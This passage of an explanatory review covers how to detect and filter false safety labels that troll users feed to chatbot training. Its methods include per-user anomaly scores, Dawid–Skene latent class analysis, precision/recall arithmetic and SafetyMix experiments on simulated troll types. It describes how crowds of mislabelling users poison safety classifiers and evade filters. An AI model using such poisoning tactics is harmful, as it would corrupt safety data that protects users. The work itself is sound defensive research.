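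Chiang and colleagues ran into this problem in a small test on Chatbot Arena. Their method scores how unusual each of a user's votes is compared with earlier votes on the same two chatbots, then combines the scores. It checks the combined score at five randomly chosen points, so that users can't time their behaviour around the checks. The researchers hand-picked 25 anomalous users, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one normal user. The anomalous users it missed sometimes behaved normally.

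They also have to decide what counts as one user. Their method groups votes by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, as does *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature. Students in a university residence may share one address, so a single troll could get all their votes removed, or their honest votes could hide the troll's. One person can also use several addresses or open new accounts.

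Limiting the number of votes per account makes this more expensive because an attacker needs more accounts, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) explains. But the limit also keeps each record short. If a troll spreads 100 labels over ten accounts, the filter has ten records of ten labels to work with, each with the uncertainty in the left column of the table. A troll who lies every time will still stand out after ten labels, but one who lies 40% of the time often won't.

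### Careless users who agree and careful users who don't

Some careless users agree with the model most of the time. In the pool of utterances behind SafetyMix, 10% are unsafe, so a user who labels everything safe would disagree with a perfect model only 10% of the time but mislabel every unsafe message. A developer could catch this by calculating separate disagreement rates for messages the model considers safe and unsafe. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does something similar for preference data, using a confusion matrix for each annotator that shows how often that person gives each label for each true answer. Sample size is again the drawback, since 100 labels from this pool would include only about ten unsafe messages.

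Evidence suggests that real careless annotators often look ordinary. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) used two datasets whose creators had already identified the spammers: safety ratings from 123 people and a survey of 207 crowdworkers. The researchers ranked participants by three common measures of reliability and removed those at the bottom. Most spammers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer instead of clicking at random.

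The filters often removed honest people with minority opinions instead of spammers. On the safety ratings, the best results came from removing only the lowest 2–4% of annotators, although 15% were spammers. On the survey, no method identified spammers more accurately than removing nobody. These measures mostly compare annotators with one another, whereas Ju and colleagues' filters compare them with a model. But that model learns from the majority's labels, so the filters could easily penalise the same people.

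A single score per user can also make an annotator who is an expert in only one domain look unreliable everywhere, as *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) points out. A nurse might label medical messages very well and everything else badly, and per-user removal would discard the good labels along with the bad. The paper instead estimates reliability separately for each example.

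Inconsistency isn't a reliable sign of trolling either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how people rated similar prompts in existing feedback datasets. In one, PRISM, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs they rated. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a person's labels might also change with the conditions they work under. If so, a user's past record would be a poor guide to their current labels.

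According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers did not filter workers by agreement in a 2022 project, though they banned a few whose data was very poor. They hoped that diverse data from many people would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

Control questions with known answers can test an unusual user without relying on the majority or the model. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. A user who provides 100 labels would therefore get ten control questions. If they got three wrong, their true error rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

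## Comparing several users' ratings of the same utterance

The cross-validation filters described so far go wrong when false labels outnumber correct ones. Ilagan proposed a method that can still work in that case. The developer shows each utterance to several users and infers the correct labels from which users agree with each other, without running a model on the text.

The idea comes from automated essay scoring. Programs that grade essays learn from human graders, some of whom are stricter than others. If several graders mark each essay, a statistician can estimate each grader's strictness and correct for it. A troll is like a grader who gives low marks to good essays and high marks to bad ones.

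The ratings form a table with one row per utterance and one column per user. Most cells stay empty in practice because nobody rates everything. This small table adapts an example of Ilagan's:

| Utterance | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | | safe |
| 2 | | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | |
| 4 | safe | | unsafe |
| 5 | | safe | unsafe |

Users A and B agree on the only utterance they both rated, and C disagrees with them every time. Utterances 1 and 2 therefore seem to form one group, and 3, 4 and 5 another.

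The simplest way to use such a table is a majority vote, which gives each utterance the label that most of its raters chose. Here it would label only utterance 3, because the other four are tied. It also weights every user equally, so if most of an utterance's raters are trolls, they decide its label.

### When two trolls outvote a helper

Suppose a developer knows that two users flip 95% of their labels and that a third is right 95% of the time. If the two trolls label an utterance unsafe and the helper labels it safe, a majority vote gives "unsafe".

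If the utterance is really safe, all three users did what they usually do, and the probability of these ratings is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857. If it is unsafe, all three did something unusual, and the probability is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. The ratings are thus 6,859 times as likely for a safe utterance as for an unsafe one. By Bayes' rule, if safe and unsafe utterances are equally common, the probability that this one is safe is

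0.857375 / (0.857375 + 0.000125) ≈ 99.99%.

Each troll's label counts as much as the helper's, but in the opposite direction. If the other two users had picked their labels at random, their ratings would have added no information, and the utterance would have been 95% likely to be safe based on the helper's label alone.

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) measures this with the score (α + β − 1)², where α is the share of unsafe items that a person labels unsafe and β is the share of safe items they label safe. A perfect helper and a troll who flips every label both score 1, while someone who guesses scores 0. In the example, the helper and the two trolls all score 0.81.

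### Learning users' habits without the answers

The developer knows neither the correct labels nor the users' rating habits. Latent class analysis estimates both together. It assumes that each utterance belongs to one of two hidden classes, and that each user has a fixed probability of choosing "unsafe" for utterances in each class.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a model of this kind for errors in patient records, where nobody knew the patient's true response. Researchers later adopted it for crowdsourcing, and *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes the move from majority voting to such models as a milestone. The usual way to fit them is expectation-maximization, or EM:

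1. Give each utterance a starting probability of being unsafe, such as the share of its raters who chose "unsafe".
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were right, and calculate how often each user chooses "unsafe" for each class and how common each class is.
3. Treat those habits as if they were right, and use Bayes' rule to recalculate each utterance's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

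For the five utterances above, the estimated probabilities of "unsafe" develop like this:

| | Utterances 1 and 2 | Utterance 3 | Utterances 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 57% | 23% | 31% |
| Round 2 | 72% | 21% | 19% |
| Round 3 | 90% | 11% | 7% |
| Round 4 | 99% | 2% | 1% |

At the start, only utterance 3 has a clear label, and A and B both gave it that label. This gives their other labels a little weight in round 1, while C's still have none. By round 2, C's labels tend to be the opposite of the estimates, so the method begins to count them in reverse.

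EM is sure only to improve the fit at each round, although Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure" in their abstract. It can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones, so the starting point matters. It can also be far too confident, as in this example, where the probabilities end up at 0 and 1, which ten ratings cannot justify. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* warns that EM often gives such implausible estimates of users' habits.

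### Which side is lying

The fitted model above treats A and B as helpers and C as a troll. But every rating in the table would be just as probable if C were the only helper and utterances 3, 4 and 5 were the unsafe ones. The ratings show that there are two groups but not which one is honest. The calculation with two trolls and one helper worked only because the developer already knew who the trolls were.

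Ilagan assumes that the larger class is the safe one. This was true of the dataset in the experiments, and any decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. In the small table, utterances 3, 4 and 5 would then be safe, which would make C the troll.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) instead assumes that the average rater does better than chance, so it would give the wrong answer if most users were consistent trolls. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) requires either an honest majority or one annotator trusted by the developer. A developer can also check some labels by hand. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to anchor a Dawid–Skene model of two AI classifiers.

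Checking by hand seems the better choice for a chatbot. The two solutions disagree about every utterance, so a few trustworthy labels would normally show which is right. Ilagan's classifier experiment already used 24 utterances, assumed to be correctly labelled, to decide when to stop training, and these could also have been used for this check.

If the direction is wrong, labels that would have been 95% right become 95% wrong. Ilagan notes that the safe-majority assumption can fail in small batches. If each utterance has a 30% chance of being unsafe, unsafe ones will outnumber safe ones in about 2% of batches of 20. A developer who sends out only the messages that users have complained about could get an unsafe majority in every batch.

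### Experiments with troll majorities

Most earlier simulations did not include a troll majority. In *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), for example, at most 40 of the 85 workers were adversaries, and two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until adversaries made up about 35% of workers. Ilagan instead made trolls 50% or 90% of users.

The utterances were real messages from a Meta safety dataset with known labels, but the users were simulated. Five users, chosen at random from 50, rated each of the 200 utterances, so 90% of the ratings table was empty. Helpers mislabelled 5% of their utterances. Trolls corrupted either 80% or 95% of theirs, by flipping the correct label ("diligent" trolls) or picking a label at random ("lazy" trolls). Either 10% or 30% of the utterances were unsafe. Ilagan compared latent class analysis with majority vote in 16 scenarios that varied these conditions.

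The next table shows what each kind of troll contributes under these settings. The last two columns give the expected accuracy of a majority vote, calculated from the set-up, not taken from Ilagan's results.

| Trolls' behaviour | Correct share of a troll's labels | Raykar and Yu's score | Majority vote, 50% trolls | Majority vote, 90% trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flip 80% | 20% | 0.36 | 64% | 13% |
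| flip 95% | 5% | 0.81 | 50% | 2% |
| randomize 80% | 60% | 0.04 | 92% | 74% |
| randomize 95% | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 89% | 63% |

Ilagan measured the accuracy of the inferred labels in 500 runs per scenario. When 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels, latent class analysis was highly accurate and always beat majority vote. When the same share of trolls randomized 95% of their labels, latent class analysis was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority vote. Ilagan found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment, with five runs per scenario, after training a safety classifier on the inferred labels and testing it on 1,000 other utterances.

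Latent class analysis beat majority vote partly because only it was allowed to assume that most utterances are safe. With 90% of users flipping 95% of their labels, a majority vote would label most utterances unsafe. A developer who believed that most were safe could reverse every result, which would raise the expected accuracy from 2% to 98%. Reversal doesn't help when there are as many trolls as helpers, because a majority vote is then right only half the time. Someone who knew each user's habits could still recover about 99.9% of the labels from five ratings per utterance, so modelling individual users can help most in mixed crowds like this.

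The results also give a reason to correct a consistent troll's labels instead of discarding them. Ilagan describes diligent trolls as "just as valuable as helpers". With 45 trolls among 50 users, removing every troll would leave about 58% of utterances with no rating, while reversing the trolls' labels keeps all five ratings for each utterance.

Trolls who rate at random produce no consistent pattern that the method could reverse. In the 90% scenario, the same 58% of utterances have five near-random ratings and none from a helper. The method also has to estimate two habits for each of 50 users from about 20 ratings per user, so it can easily treat coincidences as agreement.

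More data would help. Gao and Zhou prove that a simplified Dawid–Skene model can find a few experts in a crowd that mostly guesses, even when majority vote does no better than chance. But their proof assumes that every user rates every utterance, and with 50 users it would require about 25,000 utterances. When Raykar and Yu simulated a few good annotators among many random ones, EM clearly beat majority vote when every annotator labelled every item, but the two methods did about equally well when each annotator labelled only a few.

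### Copied, selective and missing ratings

Simulated trolls fit the method unusually well because each one lies at a fixed rate and independently of the others. This independence is the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as "a simplified version of reality". If one person uses five accounts to give the same false label, the model treats the labels as five independent pieces of evidence. Traganitis and Giannakis reduce this problem by combining the ratings of all suspected adversaries into a single vote.

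The assumption that users have fixed habits is also doubtful. As with the per-user filters, a troll who lies only about one housing estate can escape detection because their other labels are honest. Honest users can cause a similar error. Gao and Zhou describe a crowd in which half the workers are good at labeling a common kind of item but guess on a rare kind, while the other half are good at the rare kind but guess on the common one. The model gives most weight to the workers who are good at the common items, even when it is judging rare ones, and majority vote does better.

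Ilagan did not compare the method directly with cross-validation filters because that would have taken too much computation. Ilagan argues, plausibly, that those filters would also fail when the consensus is false. But the methods have not been compared when most users are helpers, which is probably the more common case on a public platform.

Latent class analysis needs little computing power but many ratings. The 8,000 runs that measured only label accuracy took about 2.2 hours without a graphics processor, or about a second each. Each user labelled 20 utterances on average, about five times as many as Ilagan estimates cross-validation would have required. The same 1,000 ratings could have covered 1,000 different utterances instead of 200.

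Users who have rated few utterances are hard to judge with this method too. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* fitted a Dawid–Skene model to 227 real annotators, and most of those with extremely low reliability scores had labelled very few examples. Ilagan's software also requires at least twice as many utterances as users, and each user must have chosen both labels at least once. If 10% of utterances are unsafe, a perfect helper who rates 20 utterances has about a 12% chance of seeing only safe ones. That helper would use only one label, so the developer would have to drop them from the analysis.

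*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need repeated ratings, because it compares each rating with the predictions of the language model being trained. Annotators choose the better of two answers. Suppose an annotator is right only 5% of the time and the model gives their choice a 60% chance of being correct. The combined probability that the choice is correct is about 7%, so training mostly pushes the model towards the other answer. However, the model learns from the same annotators, and the method starts by assuming that each is right at least half the time, so a majority of consistent trolls could mislead it.

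Repeated ratings can also reduce users' privacy. The utterances may come from people's conversations with the chatbot, and Ilagan acknowledges that users may object to others checking them. A developer could show raters a single message without the rest of the conversation, but raters would then often lack the context to judge whether it is safe.

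## Scoring a filter by precision and recall

A filter can flag a good example by mistake or miss a bad one. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled examples, 500 of them bad, and a filter flags 400 of the bad ones and 950 of the good ones. Each example has one of four possible outcomes. "Positive" means flagged, so a false positive is a good example that the filter flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
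|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives | 500 |
| Good | 950 false positives | 8,550 true negatives | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

All the usual scores come from this table:

- Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad: 400/1,350, or about 30%.
- Recall is the share of bad examples that the filter flags: 400/500, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good examples that the filter flags: 950/9,500, or 10%.
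- Prevalence is the share of all examples that are bad before filtering: 500/10,000, or 5%.
- Residual contamination is the share of bad examples among those that remain: 100/8,650, or about 1.2%.

Lawyers also measure residual contamination when they search large document collections for evidence. They call it "elusion", according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021).

The scores also depend on which labels count as bad. Here only wrong labels do, so removing a troll's correct label about the last bus is a false positive. If every label from a troll counted as bad, the same removal would be a true positive.

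### Precision depends on prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. A share π*r* of all examples is bad and flagged, and a share (1 − π)*f* is good and flagged. Therefore

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

The denominator is the share of all examples that the filter flags, *q*, which also equals π*r* divided by the precision. The filter misses a share π(1 − *r*) and leaves a share 1 − *q* in the dataset, so

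residual contamination = π(1 − *r*) / (1 − *q*).

In the example, *q* is 0.04 + 0.095 = 0.135. Now suppose the same filter, with the same recall and false-positive rate, runs on 10,000 examples, 40% of which are bad.

| | 5% bad | 40% bad |
|---|---|---|
| Examples flagged | 1,350 | 3,800 |
| Bad examples flagged | 400 | 3,200 |
| Precision | 30% | 84% |
| Precision of flagging everything | 5% | 40% |
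| Bad examples missed | 100 | 800 |
| Residual contamination | 1.2% | 12.9% |

Precision rises from 30% to 84% although the filter is no better at telling good examples from bad. The data left after filtering is also about eleven times as contaminated. Precision on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another unless both have a similar share of bad examples.

Flagging every example, or flagging examples at random, gives a baseline precision equal to the prevalence, the share of examples that are bad. A precision of 30% is six times the baseline when 5% of examples are bad, while 84% is only about twice the baseline when 40% are bad. If a filter's false-positive rate is higher than its recall, its precision falls below the baseline, and filtering leaves a dataset with a larger share of bad examples than before.

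When bad examples are rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If a filter has 80% recall and 5% of the examples are bad, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to 4.2% for half its flags to be correct. If only 1% are bad, the rate would have to fall to 0.8%.

A developer can use the formula to predict precision at a different prevalence. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (Williams, 2020) tested this with a simple classifier. The precision predicted from a test set with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases closely matched the precision on a set with 500 positive and 5,000 negative cases. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) recommends plotting precision against prevalence to show the prevalence at which a classifier stops being useful.

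The prediction assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a ready-made toxicity classifier if the messages are of the same kind, but doubtful for the cross-validation filters, whose models get worse as false labels become more common.

### Accuracy and the F-score

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. In the example with 5% bad examples, the filter makes 400 + 8,550 correct decisions, for an accuracy of 89.5%. A filter that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 95%.

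The European Union's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that this should mean precision and recall. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate, but one that removed nothing would have been about 94% accurate. Its precision was 58% and its recall 33%. It reduced the share of toxic comments only from 5.9% to 4.1%.

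The F-score combines precision and recall in one number. The most common version, F₁, is their harmonic mean:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of precision and recall when they are far apart, so a filter can't get a high F₁ by doing well on only one. The filter in the example has an F₁ of 0.43 when 5% of the examples are bad and 0.82 when 40% are. Williams gives a more general version, F_β, which weights recall more when β is above 1 and precision more when β is below 1.

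F₁ also depends on prevalence. A filter that flags everything would score about 0.10 if 5% of the examples are bad but 0.57 if 40% are, so an F₁ of 0.5 could be respectable on one dataset and useless on another. F₁ also doesn't show which kind of mistake the filter makes. Wei and colleagues object to reporting only such summary scores because they don't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

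### Choosing a threshold

Most filters produce a score, so their precision and recall depend on the threshold. The table below illustrates this with the six invented utterances from the section on single-utterance filters. Each row raises the threshold enough to flag one more utterance.

| Flag if the trust score is below | Newly flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | cow insult (false label) | 100% | 33% |
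| 0.10 | tomatoes (false label) | 100% | 67% |
| 0.50 | karaoke (correct label) | 67% | 67% |
| 0.85 | "Nobody would notice" (false label) | 75% | 100% |
| 0.90 | "too stupid" (correct label) | 60% | 100% |
| 1.00 | last bus (correct label) | 50% | 100% |

A precision-recall curve plots these pairs for all thresholds. As the filter flags more, recall never falls, while precision tends to fall but can rise, as it does here at 0.85. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) explains that the strict end of the curve can start at any precision between 0 and 100%. For example, it starts at 0 if a helper's sarcastic remark gets the most suspicious score.

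*A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) shows the trade-off on real handwriting transcriptions. The filter flags a transcription if its character error rate, a measure of how far it differs from a model's reading, is above a threshold. The two highest thresholds, 0.70 and 0.80, gave high precision but a recall below 30%. Lower thresholds caught more of the errors but also flagged more difficult samples that were correct.

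A curve doesn't tell the developer which threshold to use, as *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) points out. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Let ρ be the harm from keeping a bad example divided by the harm from losing a good one. If an example has a probability *p* of being bad, keeping it has an expected cost of ρ*p* and removing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Removal is better when

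*p* > 1/(1 + ρ).

If one bad label does as much harm as losing four good examples, ρ is 4 and the filter should remove anything with more than a 20% chance of being bad. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use this rule for filters that screen documents before a chatbot reads them. The trust score is not a probability, so before applying the rule, a developer would have to check on labelled examples how often labels with a given trust score are wrong.

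We can use the same reasoning to decide whether a filter is worth using. With 5% bad examples, the filter above loses 950 good examples to remove 400 bad ones, which is worthwhile only if keeping a bad example does at least 2.4 times as much harm as losing a good one. With 40% bad examples, it only needs to do 0.19 times as much harm. These ratios are averages over everything the filter flags. Even when the filter is worthwhile overall, the least suspicious examples it flags may be nearly all good, in which case a threshold that flags fewer examples would be better.

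Researchers can compare filters without deciding how to weigh false positives against false negatives by having each filter flag the same number of examples. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) has every filter flag a share equal to the true share of wrong labels, so *q* = π and precision equals recall. The comparison is fair, but the developer of a public chatbot doesn't know the prevalence and so can't set a threshold this way.

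Another common summary is AUROC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. It depends on neither prevalence nor the threshold. In one of Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents at the threshold it used. At a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 32.1%. The filter ranked the documents well, but its threshold was badly set. Of 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use.

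### Estimating recall when nobody knows the truth

Outside experiments, a developer sees only the bottom row of the first table, with 1,350 examples flagged and 8,650 not flagged. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because people can check a random sample of the flagged examples. Recall is harder to estimate because it also depends on the bad examples the filter missed, which are somewhere among the 8,650.

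A developer who checks only flagged examples can't learn how many bad examples the filter missed, no matter how many they check. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing any dataset with a second one that has the same flagged examples, but in which every unflagged example is bad. The developer would see the same thing in both datasets.

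The developer therefore needs two random samples. Suppose 60 of 200 sampled flagged examples are bad, and 6 of 500 sampled unflagged ones. The estimates are:

- bad examples flagged: 1,350 × 60/200 = 405
- bad examples missed: 8,650 × 6/500 ≈ 104
- recall: 405 / (405 + 104) ≈ 80%

An estimate based on only six examples is uncertain. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 500 runs from 0.44% to 2.6%, so the filter may have missed from 38 to 224 bad examples. The interval for 60 out of 200 runs from 24% to 37%. Combining the pessimistic ends of both intervals gives a recall of 59%, and combining the optimistic ends gives 93%. The point estimate is also slightly biased, as *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) notes for document searches, because recall is a ratio of uncertain quantities.

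A filter may have missed bad examples even if a sample of the unflagged data contains none. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a search selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. None of 300 sampled sentences outside the selection is relevant, and 100 of 500 inside it are. The estimated recall is 100%, but the lower limit at 95% confidence is 85.3%. The search could have missed as many as 853 relevant sentences, and that limit would have been 1,287 if one of the 300 sentences had been relevant.

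Narrower intervals need many more labels. To estimate a missed share of 1.2% to within a fifth of its value, the developer in the first example would have to check about 4,100 of the 8,650 unflagged examples. Wei and colleagues reduce this work with stratified sampling. They group the unflagged comments by a classifier's toxicity score, label a few from each group, and then label more from the groups where the first labels were most mixed. They weight each group by its size in the overall estimate. The best version saved up to half the labels, while the worst needed about as many as plain random sampling. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still provide the labels.

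A developer who uses the sample to adjust the threshold needs a new sample to measure the adjusted filter, because the old one influenced the choice of threshold. The people checking the sample also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly reject 1% of the good examples in the unflagged sample, they will report about 11 bad ones instead of 6, which nearly doubles the estimated number of missed examples.

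### Confident learning against a full human review

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes a check of every label in a dataset, rather than a sample. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letters, invoices and résumés. Over about two years, seven undergraduates compared every page's label with written criteria, and the project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about. The error rate in the training data was 9.0% in the full review, compared with 8.1% in an earlier sample of 16,000 training pages, counted the same way. The difference is about twice the sampling error, perhaps because people who see a whole category notice patterns that a sample doesn't show.

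The researchers then used the review to score confident learning, the filter with a separate threshold for each class, on the 40,000 test pages. In the review, 4,719 of these labels (11.8%) were judged wrong or uncertain, and the researchers counted both as wrong. The predictions came from eleven models trained on the original labels of other pages. The table shows four of these models, and its last column is calculated using the formula above.

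| Model | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall | Residual contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 2.2% | 57.1% | 10.5% | 10.8% |
| RoBERTa (text) | 5.1% | 51.2% | 22.1% | 9.7% |
| VGG-16 (image) | 6.3% | 42.6% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| AlexNet (image) | 5.3% | 39.7% | 17.8% | 10.2% |

These rows all use the default settings and include the highest and lowest precision and recall of the eleven models. Precision was three to five times the baseline of 11.8%, so the flags would help a person decide which pages to check first. But removing the flagged pages would only reduce the share of wrong labels from 11.8% to about 10%.

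LayoutLMv3 was the most accurate of the eleven models when scored against the original labels, but it had the lowest recall as a filter. A plain disagreement filter found more of the errors, with a recall of 23.5–38.4% and a precision of 38.3–53.3%. When the researchers inspected the 4,719 most suspicious pages, as many as there were wrong labels, they found that 34.5–40.0% were mislabeled. A looser threshold would therefore have helped, but the filter would still have missed most of the errors.

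*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* attributes the low recall to systematic errors. Across the whole collection, 84% of the relabelled letters were really memos, and a model trained on many memos labelled "letter" learns to classify them as letters. These errors resemble those of the trolls who label insults about one housing estate as safe. Duplicates may have contributed too, since about 35% of the test pages have a copy or near-copy in the training data, possibly with the same wrong label. The review is also an imperfect standard, because some pages fit several categories and the reviewers' agreement on a sample of 1,500 pages was substantial but not complete.

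Precision can be misleading on its own, as the results for separate categories show. The filter did worse on letters than on résumés. It found only 12.3% of the wrong labels among letters, compared with 32.0% among résumés, and it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the correctly labelled letters, compared with about 1% of the correctly labelled résumés. Its precision, averaged over the models, was still higher for letters (68.5%, compared with 39.1% for résumés) because 30.7% of their labels were wrong, compared with 1.5% for résumés.

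## Tests on simulated trolls

Researchers who simulate trolls know which labels are false because they created them, so they don't need a long review like that of RVL-CDIP. They can score a filter immediately, then train a model on the filtered data to check whether a filter that detects more false labels produces a better model. Ju and colleagues did both with their benchmark, SafetyMix, and found that the filter with the better score sometimes didn't produce the better model.

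### The messages and the users

SafetyMix combines real messages with simulated users. For the unsafe messages, *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) asked crowdworkers to write things that would not be acceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. In the "standard" set, the workers could write anything offensive. In the "adversarial" set, they had to write offensive messages that a classifier would fail to detect. About 18% of the standard offensive messages contained profanity, compared with at most 2.6% of the adversarial ones, which relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world. The safe messages in both sets are ordinary small talk between people discussing their interests, so only the unsafe adversarial messages are unusually hard to classify.

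Ju and colleagues drew messages from a pool of 30,000, 10% of them unsafe, and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Each experiment had 200 messages for training and 24 for validation, which they used to decide when to stop training. They kept these sets small on purpose because the task would otherwise have been too easy. Half the users were helpers and half were trolls of a single type.

A label-transition matrix describes how a type of user labels messages. Its first row gives the probabilities that the user will label a safe message "safe" or "unsafe", and its second row gives the same probabilities for an unsafe message. The table shows both rows for each type of user, using the 80% mislabelling rate from the main experiments.

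| User | Messages | Safe message: "safe", "unsafe" | Unsafe message: "safe", "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | standard | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Troll | standard | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Master troll | adversarial | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Lazy troll | standard | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Safe troll | standard and adversarial | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Unsafe troll | standard and adversarial | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
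| Gaslight troll | adversarial, unsafe only | none | 1, 0 |

The numbers for the lazy troll are based on the assumption that this user chooses 80% of their labels by coin flip and gets half of those right. The helpers always label correctly, unlike those in Ilagan's experiments.

The final classifier then labels 1,000 standard messages, 900 safe and 100 unsafe. Ju and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the classifier's accuracy on safe messages and on unsafe ones. By this measure, a classifier that labels every message safe has an error rate of 50%, even though it labels 90% of the messages correctly.

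### Error rates and detection scores

With helpers only and no filter, the classifier had an error rate of 4%. When half the users were standard trolls, the error rate rose to 31%. Oracle removal, which discards exactly the bad examples, reduced it to 8%. Each cell in the next table gives the classifier's error rate, followed by the filter's precision and recall in brackets, all as percentages.

| Method | Troll | Master troll | Safe troll | Unsafe troll | Lazy troll | Gaslight troll |
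|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31 | 29 | 21 | 22 | 16 | 21 |
| Oracle removal | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 24 | 28 | 16 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Per-example flipping | 23 (57/68) | 20 (55/63) | 18 (52/49) | 17 (59/56) | 11 (56/91) | 29 (29/12) |
| Per-example removal | 19 (57/68) | 18 (55/63) | 20 (52/49) | 21 (59/56) | 8 (56/91) | 31 (29/12) |
| Per-user removal | 23 (67/69) | 23 (68/64) | 20 (48/95) | 21 (52/95) | 13 (53/59) | 38 (100/63) |
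| Per-user plus per-example removal | 12 (54/83) | 11 (55/79) | 10 (40/96) | 10 (44/97) | 8 (46/86) | 28 (68/63) |
| PURR | 15 (52/95) | 14 (55/84) | 17 (23/6) | 21 (56/27) | 9 (39/96) | 30 (22/7) |

Most of these numbers are averages over ten runs. Soft bootstrapping and PURR had only five because they have more settings to tune. Differences of one or two points probably don't mean much.

Per-user plus per-example removal had the lowest error rate against every type of troll except the gaslight troll, though it tied for lowest against the lazy troll. Per-user removal alone never beat per-example removal and did worse against four of the six types. Ju and colleagues' conclusion that user-based methods work best therefore holds for the combined method but not for per-user removal alone. The advantage seems to come from combining the two kinds of evidence.

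Master trolls did about as much damage as standard trolls, although their messages were supposed to be harder. One likely reason is that their safe messages were the same small talk everyone else sent.

### How much each filter removes

With standard trolls, 40% of all labels were wrong. At this rate, the formulas from the previous section roughly estimate what each filter left in the data. The counts below are for 200 training messages.

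| Method | Share removed | Correct labels left | False labels left | Residual contamination | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 120 | 80 | 40% | 31% |
| Oracle removal | 40% | 120 | 0 | 0% | 8% |
| Per-example removal | 48% | 79 | 26 | 24% | 19% |
| Per-user removal | 41% | 93 | 25 | 21% | 23% |
| Per-user plus per-example removal | 61% | 63 | 14 | 18% | 12% |
| PURR | 73% | 50 | 4 | 7% | 15% |

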